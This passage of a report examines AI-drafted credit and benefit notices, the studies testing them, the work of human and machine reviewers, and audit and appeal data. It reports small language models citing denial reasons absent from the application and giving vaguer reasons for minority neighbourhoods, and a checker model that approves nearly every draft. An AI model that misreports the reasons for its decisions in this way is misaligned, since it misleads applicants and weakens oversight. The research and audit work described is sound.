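The same pattern appears in mortgage decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four small open models reconsider 8,373 real applications that US lenders had denied and choose from nine standard reason codes. Each application appeared twice, once with the income level and minority share of its actual neighbourhood, and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same.

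The models' reasons overlapped little with the lenders'. Average overlap scores, calculated by dividing the number of reason codes on both lists by the number on either, were between 0.21 and 0.40. If a lender cited one reason and a model cited that reason and two others, the score would be 0.33. The low overlap doesn't prove that the models misreported their own reasoning, because they had less information than the lenders and were making a fresh decision.

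Reasons that had no basis in the prompt are harder to excuse. The applications contained nothing about credit history, but one model trained specially for finance often cited it anyway. Among Georgia applications that it denied in both versions, it cited credit history in 52.6% of cases with the real, majority-Black neighbourhood and 45.9% with the white one. An applicant who received that reason could spend months repairing a credit record that was not part of the application.

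Another model, from Mistral, denied the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons for the denials. It chose "other" in 51.3% of denials for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 7.7% for the matched white neighbourhoods. An audit of approval rates would miss this difference. "Other" is also the least useful code to the applicant, and a lender that sent it without filling in the actual reason would violate Regulation B.

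Instructions to be fair made this problem worse. The researchers compared the two versions in 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group. In the basic test, "other" was significantly more common for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of them. When the researchers told the models to comply with ECOA and avoid bias, the number rose to 35. The models may have responded to the warning about discrimination by becoming vaguer.

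All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't use the input format the developers had trained them on. The prompts also contained little financial detail, which may have pushed the models to rely on the neighbourhood. The exact gaps shouldn't be applied to a lender's system, but any lender can easily test whether its model invents a credit problem from an empty field.

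### What the tests have in common

| Study | What the writing model received | What the test measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arunkumar V | The facts and the full rules | Whether changing the cited facts could win approval | Yes in 92–99% of denials with several reasons for commercial models, 23–70% for small ones |
| Pratama and Tseng | Four factors with their directions | Whether the text matched the attributions | Three of the four factors named had the wrong direction, in one case |
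| *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* | Three factors with their SHAP values | Accuracy, coverage and tone, and gaps between groups | 60.5–98.0% of directions correct for loans |
| Geng and colleagues | The applicant's data without reasons | Whether the model found the top four factors | About two of four at best |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A short application without reasons | Whether reasons changed with the neighbourhood | Yes, in all four models |

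A letter or a model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The housing letter was accurate but offered no recourse, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model on loans but gave non-white law applicants shorter explanations. A lender that reports only an accuracy figure for its drafting model has therefore not shown whether its letters offer recourse or whether its explanations differ by race.

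None of the five studies examined letters that a lender had actually sent. Agarwal and colleagues come closest, but their data has only the reason codes that lenders reported. No study scored deadlines, amounts due or required legal paragraphs, although a mistake in any of these can undo a foreclosure. In every test, the model's first draft was the final version, with no employee to correct it.

Across the tests, models that were given the reasons made far fewer errors than models that had to find them. This difference was usually larger than the gap between good and mediocre models. The strongest open model in Arunkumar V's study scored 97% with the rules and 58% without them.

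### Checking drafts by machine

Because a well-designed system already has the correct reasons on file, software can compare each draft with them before anyone sends it. For Ellen Marsh's letter, the check would work like this:

1. The decision software saves a record: loan denied, reason "card balances too high in relation to limits", 60 days to request the credit report.
2. The drafting model writes the letter.
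3. A second program, usually another language model that can't see the record, lists every factual claim in the letter.
4. Ordinary code compares the list with the record. If the letter blames late payments or gives Marsh 30 days, the code finds a mismatch.
5. The system blocks the letter and sends a fixed template instead, or passes it to an employee.

The program in step 3 should not be given the record, because a model that has the right answer might extract it even if the letter doesn't state it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* used this arrangement to score its letters. When the researchers checked 100 extractions by hand, 94 were completely correct.

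The other six show the method's drawback. Suppose a lender sends 20,000 denials a year and 400 of the drafts (2%) contain a real mismatch. If the extractor also misreads 6% of letters and every misreading triggers an alarm, the method will block about 1,200 good letters, and roughly three alarms in four will be false. That hardly matters if the fallback is a template that meets the legal requirements. But an employee who has to clear each alarm will soon learn that most of them are false.

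A simpler design skips the extraction and asks a second model to compare the draft with the record directly. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open models in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, but not on credit notices. The best writing model got 209 of its 940 explanations wrong. According to the paper's results table, the best checking model caught 182 of those (87%) and wrongly rejected 18 correct explanations. The paper's text gives the number caught as 164. By the table's figures, errors fell from 22% of all drafts to about 4% of those the checker accepted.

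Another model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did much worse, catching only 9 of the same 209 errors. Its accuracy was still 76%, because most drafts were fine and it approved nearly everything. A checker that approved every draft would have scored 78%, so a lender choosing such a tool should ask what share of the errors it catches.

Mermigkis and colleagues also sent rejected drafts back to the model that wrote them, along with the checker's comments. In a sample of 65 faulty explanations, the checker eventually accepted revised versions of 63 with most combinations of models. The process typically took about three minutes per explanation. However, the checker's acceptance doesn't prove that a draft is right, and revising a draft until it is accepted may leave an error that the checker can't detect.

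Either kind of check can only be as good as the record behind it:

| Error | Can the check find it? |
|---|---|
| The letter adds a factor that isn't in the record | Yes |
| The letter reverses a factor's direction | Yes, if the record includes directions |
| The letter leaves out the most important factor | Yes |
| The letter gives a wrong date or amount | Yes, if the record has the right one |
| The letter replaces "pawn shops" with "spending patterns" | Sometimes, because a lenient comparison may treat them as a match |
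| The letter names one of several independent reasons | Only if the record lists them all |
| The reason table picked the wrong phrase | No |
| The attributions misdescribe the decision model | No |
| The credit file contains someone else's card | No |

The next-to-last error may be fairly common. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME on the same decision model and found that the two methods shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top factor ranked only eleventh under SHAP. A letter that accurately copied either list would pass the check.

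Past defaults also had very little weight in the system's attributions, because the decision model relied on an internal loan grade that, according to the paper, already took them into account. A letter generated from those figures would cite the grade, omit the defaults, and still pass a check against the record. The applicant would learn almost nothing from the term "loan grade" and, if the recorded default belonged to someone else, could not tell from the letter where to look for the error.

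## Experiments on people who check machine-written drafts

No published experiment appears to have measured how many mistakes people catch in AI-drafted credit denials or default letters. Existing lending experiments test how people and software make loan decisions together. In one field experiment, human intervention improved those decisions only when it was based on identifiable signals instead of intuition, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). That finding applies to errors in the decision, but not to wrong reasons or wording in the letter.

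The nearest substitute for experiments on legal notices is research on doctors who answer patients' messages. In more than 100 US health systems, a language model can draft the reply, which a doctor reviews and edits before sending. Like a notice, the reply goes to one person who will probably act on it.

The comparison doesn't hold for the information a reviewer needs. A doctor can often tell that a draft is wrong from the patient's message and medical training, but a loan officer, however experienced, needs the scorecard to spot a wrong reason in a denial letter. Still, notices are repetitive, much of their text is fixed, and the right answer is often on file. With that file open, checking a notice could well be easier than checking medical advice.

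### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

The main experiment is by Biro and colleagues, who published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation and edit them before "sending". Four of the drafts contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

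| Error in the draft | Nearest equivalent in a notice |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | A wrong digit in the amount due |
| Out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination | A repossession form that the state has since replaced |
| No mention that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot and needed urgent attention | A default letter that leaves out the deadline to pay |
| A stomach bug given as the likely cause of a child's symptoms, which pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes | A believable but wrong reason for a denial |

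epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each of four errors in AI-drafted patient messages. Only five flagged a child's ketoacidosis, and one doctor dealt with all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

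Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Roughly four to eight others per draft edited it but left the error in. A lender that counts edits to show that its staff read the letters would therefore count some failed reviews as successes.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% considered them safe to use. Only 70% agreed that the drafts were accurate, so some of the doctors who trusted them did not agree.

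The study was small enough that each doctor accounts for five percentage points. It also had no comparison group that reviewed the same drafts under a colleague's name, so it shows how often doctors missed errors but not how many they missed because software wrote the draft. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but tired doctors might miss just as many errors in a colleague's draft.

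Doctors seem to behave differently in live use than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed edits before sending. A doctor in a pilot can ignore a poor draft and write a new reply, which removes some errors without anyone having to spot them. An employee who has to approve a queue of 300 denials is in a position closer to that of the doctors in the simulation.

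### Reviewers who could check the original

The best-known evidence that review works is a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, reported by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016 and counted the errors at each stage. An error was clinically significant if it could change the note's meaning and so affect the patient's care. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite this fall in *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, to show that human review makes a meaningful difference.

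| Stage | Notes with at least one clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited the note | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut the number of errors by 91%, and the doctors then cut the remaining errors by about half. Most of the improvement therefore came from people whose whole job was to make the text match a recording. The doctors had a harder task, since most of the obvious errors were gone by the time they saw the notes. But some doctors clearly didn't read what they signed. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a visible blank for the doctor to fill in, and 16 signed notes still had these marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant.

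One error got past both the transcriptionist and the doctor. The doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours *as needed* for pain, and the software dropped "as needed". O'Kane and colleagues explain that omissions are especially hard to find because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. A reviewer would face the same problem with the public housing letter that mentioned the family's assets but left out its home.

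Speech software has changed since 2016, but its transcripts still need editing. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* tested eight systems on 100 recordings of surgical case reports. Between 30% and 68% of the unedited transcripts had at least one clinically significant error, depending on the system.

#### Law students and debt cases

The experiment closest to consumer finance involved court papers. When a consumer doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the collector can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. Court staff are supposed to check the request first. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check such requests from real California cases brought by companies that buy old debts.

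The students checked seven requirements, such as whether the evidence supported the balance and whether the company had sued within four years of the last payment. They received 80 minutes of training and a checklist, and had up to ten minutes to review each case file, which averaged about 55 pages. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, an AI assistant. For each requirement, it recommended an answer and quoted the passages or tables supporting it, with a link to the highlighted page in the file.

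Adding up the published rates for the seven requirements gives these approximate totals:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 105 | 81 (77%) | 87 (83%) |
| Sound items wrongly rejected, out of 1,414 | 155 (11%) | 85 (6%) |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 36 seconds |

Even without the assistant, the students caught more than twice the share of errors that the doctors did, but they also rejected a lot of sound paperwork. When checking the date of the last payment, for instance, they found 32 of 35 defects but wrongly rejected about 44 of the 182 sound items. Anyone can get a high catch rate by objecting often, so a lender should never accept a catch rate without the number of false alarms.

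The assistant helped mainly by cutting those false alarms nearly in half. Its effect on catching defects was uneven. With the assistant, students caught 18 of 19 defects in whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, up from 11. They caught 16 of 24 defects in the debtor's address, down from 18, although a difference of two could easily be chance.

The court's staff did much worse. In a sample of 100 requests, they rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had major defects that should have prevented judgment. The unaided students rejected 79% of cases with such defects. Court staff have far more experience, but they may have as little as four minutes per case and don't use the researchers' checklist. The researchers thought the checklist alone might have improved accuracy, and a lender could copy it cheaply.

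### Why the catch rates differ

These studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on one difference, the type of error, because the same people looked for several types. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" ("Scope" is a category of emissions), and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers, not an AI, had written the statements so that they could control the errors.

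| Type of error | Catch rate | Nearest equivalent in a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented figure | 82% | $460 due instead of $640 |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | A balance from one date that the letter labels with another |
| Figure that the task's rules exclude | 31% | "Incomplete application" when the lender had enough information to decide |

The catch rate fell from 82% to 31% with the same reviewers, the same screen and the source table in view. The rules were also at the bottom of every screen, so being able to see them wasn't enough. The workers weren't experts in emissions reporting, and trained compliance staff would presumably do better with rules they use every day. Still, a single catch rate for "errors in letters" could hide that reviewers catch nearly all typing mistakes but few wrong reasons.

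Having the source record seems to matter too. The transcriptionists had the recording, the students had the case file and the online workers had the table, and all three groups caught most of the errors they could find by comparing the draft with its source. Expertise can't replace the record when a draft gives the wrong reason, and it didn't keep the doctors from missing errors even when those errors were medical.

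The evidence on whether people check more accurately when they take longer is mixed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the time people took had almost no correlation with their accuracy. After allowing for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, slower workers were somewhat more accurate, but they also rejected more correct statements. Extra time probably helps most when the reviewer has something to look up.

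None of these experiments tested error rates as low as a lender would hope for. Four of the doctors' 18 drafts were wrong (22%), as were at least 40% of the statements in *Bias in the Loop*. About 7% of the items the law students checked had defects. If only 2% of a lender's drafts are wrong, a reviewer will see 49 good letters for each bad one, and attention may drift. Beck and colleagues found that people checked later statements just as carefully whether the first three were correct or wrong. This is reassuring for the first ten items a person checks, but it is little evidence of how carefully they would check the thousandth.

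### Whether people trust a machine's draft too much

Automation bias is hard to demonstrate from missed errors alone. A better test gives everyone the same faulty documents and changes only who they are told wrote them. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues ran such a test with managers in HR and finance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the study's public registration, describes documents such as job descriptions and budgets, with the same planted errors for everyone.

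The managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents. Some were told that an AI tool had written them, some that a human colleague called Alex had, and some that an "AI employee" called Alex-3 had. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant across the 813 reliable responses. On this evidence, professionals don't automatically check a document less carefully because software wrote it.

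The exception was managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. In that subgroup, those told that Alex-3 had done the work checked it 16% less intensively than those told an AI tool had done it. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) also reports that the Alex-3 group caught substantially fewer mistakes. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) gives the headline figure as 18% fewer errors caught. The effect on checking appeared only in this subgroup, though a reader could easily take the headline figure as a result for managers in general. These companies had chosen to list AI agents, so something else about them may explain part of the difference.

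In *Bias in the Loop*, people who had said in a survey a week earlier that they disliked AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct statements. People who liked AI let more errors through. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random and fewer than half of the workers had answered the survey. Even so, a lender might reconsider choosing its reviewers from the team that advocated for the software.

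### Remedies and what they cost

Showing reviewers the evidence has the best support so far. The important feature of the law students' assistant was its quotations from the file, which let the students check a claim faster than they could have found the answer themselves. Worledge and colleagues contrast these quotations with feature attributions such as SHAP, and cite earlier research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept a model's wrong recommendations. An attribution table can therefore make a bad decision look well founded, even when it helps a reviewer check the letter's wording.

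Making it easy to object also helps. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to type in the right value whenever they rejected a statement. Those workers rejected fewer statements, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for the others). Missing an error in a notice is usually worse than holding a correct notice for a day, so the reviewer should be able to stop a letter with one click and leave the rewriting to someone else.

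Cost also affects whether people ask for a second opinion. In one group of managers, 98% asked for another review when Wiles and her colleagues told them it would be free, and 45% did when told it would be costly. A lender that charges its teams for every letter they send to the legal department should expect them to ask for fewer reviews.

Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small and most workers couldn't win it, so a better scheme might do more, though no bonus would help someone who doesn't understand the rule.

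#### Time spent editing

Careful review uses up some of the time the drafting model saves. In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth presented the largest study of this problem, based on 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reported that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would spend writing their own.

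*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used software to compare AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written, and estimated how much a clinician would need to add and delete. It didn't time any doctors. Compared with starting from nothing, drafts from the best models would reduce the editing by 25% to 26%, while another clinician's reply would reduce it by only 24%. Much of the editing therefore comes from differences in how clinicians like to write, so a draft that needs heavy editing isn't necessarily wrong.

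Some of the differences matter. One patient, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux, complained of constant nausea. The AI wrote that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. Without special instructions, the small models in the study included questions about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

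Tim Burdick, a doctor on the Dartmouth team, guesses that drafts will help substantially only once doctors edit less than 30% of the content. Measured savings so far are small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved clinicians at New York University about 20 seconds per reply, and that reviewing and editing might cancel out the gain.

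Credit denial notices should need much less editing because they don't need a personal style. Reviewers spend their time consulting the scorecard and the credit file instead. A lender that bought a drafting model to save labour will be tempted to skip that step, but a reviewer who skips it can catch little more than typing errors and missing paragraphs.

### What a catch rate means for 100,000 letters

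Suppose a lender drafts 100,000 letters a year and 2% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. If reviewers read every draft and catch 30% of the wrong ones, a slightly lower share than the doctors caught, they stop 600 wrong letters and send 1,400. Reviewing all the drafts at two minutes each takes about 3,300 hours.

If reviewers caught 77% of the wrong letters, as the law students did with flawed items, only 460 would go out. But if they also stopped 11% of the correct letters, as the students did with sound items, they would hold up about 10,800. Someone would have to recheck each one and might put a wrong reason into a correct letter.

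The lender could instead check a random sample. The chance that 150 letters include at least one wrong one is

$$1-0.98^{150}\approx 0.95.$$

On average, the sample would contain three wrong letters. The 95% is the chance that a wrong letter is in the sample, however, and someone still has to recognise it. If the people checking the sample also catch only 30% of errors, the chance that they find any is

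$$1-(1-0.02\times 0.30)^{150}\approx 0.59.$$

They would need to read about 500 letters to get back to 95%. It makes more sense to check 150 letters properly, with the scorecard, the credit file and the lender's rules open. At 20 minutes each, that takes 50 hours, a small fraction of what skimming all 100,000 would take.

Fixing the three wrong letters found in the sample still leaves about 1,997 wrong letters. The sample's usefulness depends on what caused the errors. If the reason table wrongly links a low card score to "length of employment", a reviewer can find the fault from one wrong letter, and ordinary software can find every other letter with the same code. The lender can correct all of them if it checks the sample before posting the batch, and Regulation B's 30-day deadline usually leaves time for that. If the drafting model makes unrelated slips, the sample only shows roughly how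 many letters are wrong.

Random samples also tend to miss rare faults. A mistake that affects 100 of the 100,000 letters, perhaps because they all go to one small state, has a 14% chance of appearing in a sample of 150. The lender should therefore sample each state's template and each type of letter separately.

Automatic comparison with the record can catch many of the unrelated slips. If all 2,000 errors contradicted the record, a checker as good as the best one Mermigkis and colleagues tested, which caught 87%, would miss about 260. People could then spend their time on errors such a checker can't find.

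### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is and when to override it. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that employee takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the software.

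This could happen with notices. The lender that sends 1,400 wrong letters a year could truthfully offer the reassurance that "a trained employee reviews every letter." Staff involvement didn't prevent large-scale error in Michigan's unemployment system either, where the agency later reversed many fraud findings that employees had helped to make.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the reviewers and keep the software.

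The best reply is that review helps the people whose letters it corrects, even when it fails most of the time. In the example, it spares 600 people a wrong letter. Green could answer that nobody would have allowed the system without the promise of review, so all 2,000 people would have avoided a wrong letter. Whether that is true depends on the law. Under US credit law, a lender can automate its denial letters with no reviewer, so removing the reviewer there would add 600 wrong letters. Green's objection is stronger for medical denials in states where an insurer can lawfully use software only if a clinician is involved. It is also stronger for public agencies such as Nevada's, which reassured doubtful legislators by promising that a referee would verify each ruling.

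His evidence is also mainly about people second-guessing predictions and recommendations, which often can't be checked against a known answer. Comparing a letter with a record is a narrower task, and the transcriptionists and law students did it fairly well. Rules can also require more than a person's presence. Colorado, for example, requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence.

None of this provides the evidence Green demands, but a lender could gather it quite cheaply. Over several months, it could slip 100 drafts into the reviewers' normal queue, each with a known wrong reason, wrong date or missing paragraph, and block them from being posted. If the reviewers caught 30, their true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 21% and 40%. The lender should also count how many good letters they stopped.

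## Audits, appeals and surveys of notices already sent

Planting errors in a reviewer's queue measures what the reviewer catches from then on, but an organisation can also recheck letters it has already sent. Few have done so publicly, and the most detailed example is from Michigan.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify people who had claimed benefits dishonestly and to set their penalties. The program applied fixed rules and was not a language model. It settled some cases by itself and referred others to an investigator.

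The agency later rechecked every finding that the accused person hadn't appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who handled the case | Fraud findings | Share the agency reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
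| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of these findings and was refunding more than $20.8 million. The reversal rate was much lower for findings that an investigator had handled than for the others, but it was still nearly half.

Michigan Public's *State review* reported a higher figure, 93%, in December 2016, during the first stage of the recheck, when the agency had reversed 20,965 of 22,427 computer-only findings. Both figures can be right if the agency reversed a smaller share of the remaining findings. The final 85% amounts to about 34,200 reversals, so about 13,200 of the other 17,768 findings, or 74%, would have been reversed.

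That calculation assumes the final total includes the whole first batch, which is hard to confirm because the agency's counts changed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's May 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, counted more than 20,000 computer-only cases and roughly 28,000 with "some level of staff involvement". By August the computer-only count had doubled and the staff-involved count had fallen by about 5,000. Neither announcement explains the change, so the two groups may be less distinct than the final percentages suggest.

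### Why the gap doesn't measure the investigators

The figures don't show that human review cut the error rate from 85% to 44%, because the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random and its August announcement doesn't explain how it chose them. If the program referred the cases with the best evidence, the investigators' group would have had a lower reversal rate even if they had approved every case without reading it.

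By a rough calculation, the investigators would have had to catch about 86% of the program's wrong findings for review alone to explain the gap. Of 1,000 findings from the program, 850 would be wrong and 150 right. If the investigators kept all 150 correct findings, they would have had to reject about 732 of the wrong ones, so that the remaining 118 made up 44% of the findings they kept.

That seems unlikely. The law students who checked debt cases caught 77% of defects, with a checklist and the full file, and they also rejected some sound paperwork. Michigan's investigators were also working under a policy that produced most of the errors. In May 2017, when the agency had rechecked about half of the cases with staff involvement, it gave these reasons for the 6,872 reversals so far:

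| Reason for the reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged the person's wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The agency contacted the person and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing office had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Averaging earnings over a quarter can make it look as if a claimant hid income in weeks when he had none. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. His employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden $500 of earnings in every week he claimed benefits. An investigator who checked only the arithmetic would not catch the error.

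The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator could have caught these errors only by questioning the agency's own method, which is a lot to expect of someone with many cases waiting. Changing the rule would have prevented nearly three-quarters of these reversals without any review of individual letters. The 15% that were based on new information better support human review, because the agency got that information by contacting the person, and an investigator could have done that before sending the finding.

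#### What a reversal meant

Reversing a fraud finding didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. A letter asking them to repay the money could have been correct, but the fraud accusation and the penalty were mistakes.

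In the wage-averaging cases, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and many employers didn't cooperate. Some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming. The 85% and 44% are best read as the shares of fraud findings the agency couldn't defend, which is still damning because the letters carried financial penalties.

All of these were errors in the decision. The agency didn't count letters that gave a different reason from the one it had acted on, or that misstated a deadline. It started a separate review of all the letters it sends during the claims process and planned to update them, but it hasn't published an error rate for them.

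The Michigan numbers can't be applied to a drafting model either. The state's program made the same mistake whenever it was given the same facts, so the agency could find thousands of bad cases by looking for averaged wages. A language model that occasionally invents a late payment leaves no such pattern, so a later recheck would have to compare each letter with its file.

#### The people who never appealed

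Appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, while in 62,784 cases the person never appealed. Even if all those appeals had succeeded, about nine in ten of the fraud findings the agency eventually overturned would have been against people who hadn't appealed. Few letters give people a stronger reason to object than one that accuses them of fraud and imposes a penalty, so errors in milder letters may well go unchallenged more often.

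In August 2015, Michigan stopped issuing automated fraud findings and had trained staff make them all. In the year to September 2016, judges still reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. The figure doesn't measure how well the new process worked, because it covers all kinds of appeals, some probably from before the switch, and people often brought facts to the hearing that the agency hadn't seen. But it gives no reason to think that having staff make the findings solved the problem.

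### What examiners found at auto lenders

The best public evidence on credit denials comes from CFPB examiners, who can see a lender's models and records. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of auto lenders, some of whose scoring models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders hadn't done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, including in how they chose reasons for denials based on a model's score. They also hadn't validated that this selection process gave accurate results.

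The examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods. By the time of the report, the lenders had rewritten their policies and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reading.

This finding is more relevant here than Michigan's because it is about the stated reason, but it is much less precise. The CFPB didn't publish how many letters gave wrong reasons, and it may not have known. An untested method can still be right most of the time. The CFPB also refers to lenders in the plural to keep them anonymous, so the finding could concern a single company.

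A lender that has never tested its method can't know whether its letters are accurate. Having staff read the letters wouldn't help much, because a letter that copies a wrong reason from the method's output will still match that output. The examiners found the gap by asking how the lenders had tested the method, which didn't require reading any letters.

The report relied on the two circulars on complex models, which the CFPB withdrew four months later. No later federal examination report on AI and denial reasons appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the validation reports satisfied the examiners. State insurance regulators are preparing to look at similar questions. *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (InsuranceNewsNet, 2025) reports that they planned to test templates and checklists for asking insurers which AI systems they use and how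 they manage the risks. The pilot doesn't seem to have produced published findings yet.

### Whether recipients catch errors

Health insurance has the best data on what happens when recipients object to a notice. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that serve more than half of Medicare's members. In 2024 these plans refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

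The 80.7% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the error rate for all refusals. For every 1,000 refusals, about 115 led to an appeal and about 93 of those succeeded. Nobody checked the other 885, so the insurers' error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all of those refusals were correct, to 98%, if all were wrong. The appeals data can't narrow that range because people choose whether to appeal, and presumably do so more often when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to help.

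The Michigan agency reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed and reversed 70% of them. Insurers may be far more accurate than that program was, but their low appeal rate doesn't prove it.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was careless, because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document. For example, an insurer might refuse a scan because the file doesn't show that the patient tried physiotherapy, then approve it on appeal when the doctor sends the physiotherapy records. The refusal was reasonable given the file, and the notice was useful because it told the doctor what to send. The national totals don't separate appeals like this from those that corrected a blunder.

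#### Newer figures

Since March 2026, insurers in several federal programmes have had to publish their own rates. KFF collected them for the largest insurers in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The table also includes KFF's figures on claims for treatment patients had already received, from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Marketplace plans are those people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act.

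| Type of denial | Year | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, advance approval | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, standard requests, largest insurers | 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, standard requests, largest insurers | 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, standard requests, largest insurers | 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
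| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment | 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |

The apparent fall in the success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals, from 80.7% to 67%, may not be real. The 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by each insurer's membership. Success rates also vary widely between insurers. In 2025, Centene reversed more than 90% of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so a high rate could come from a handful of cases.

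What happens after a failed appeal may explain part of the difference between programmes. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that this makes the plans review the first appeal more carefully. The other two programmes have no such automatic check. If the inspectors are right that the prospect of outside review improves internal review, a lender could copy this cheaply by sending someone outside the department a sample of the complaints in which it upheld its own decision.

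Marketplace patients almost never appeal an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment they have already had. Insurers refused about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed about 263,000 of them, or about three in every 1,000. About a third of those appeals succeeded.

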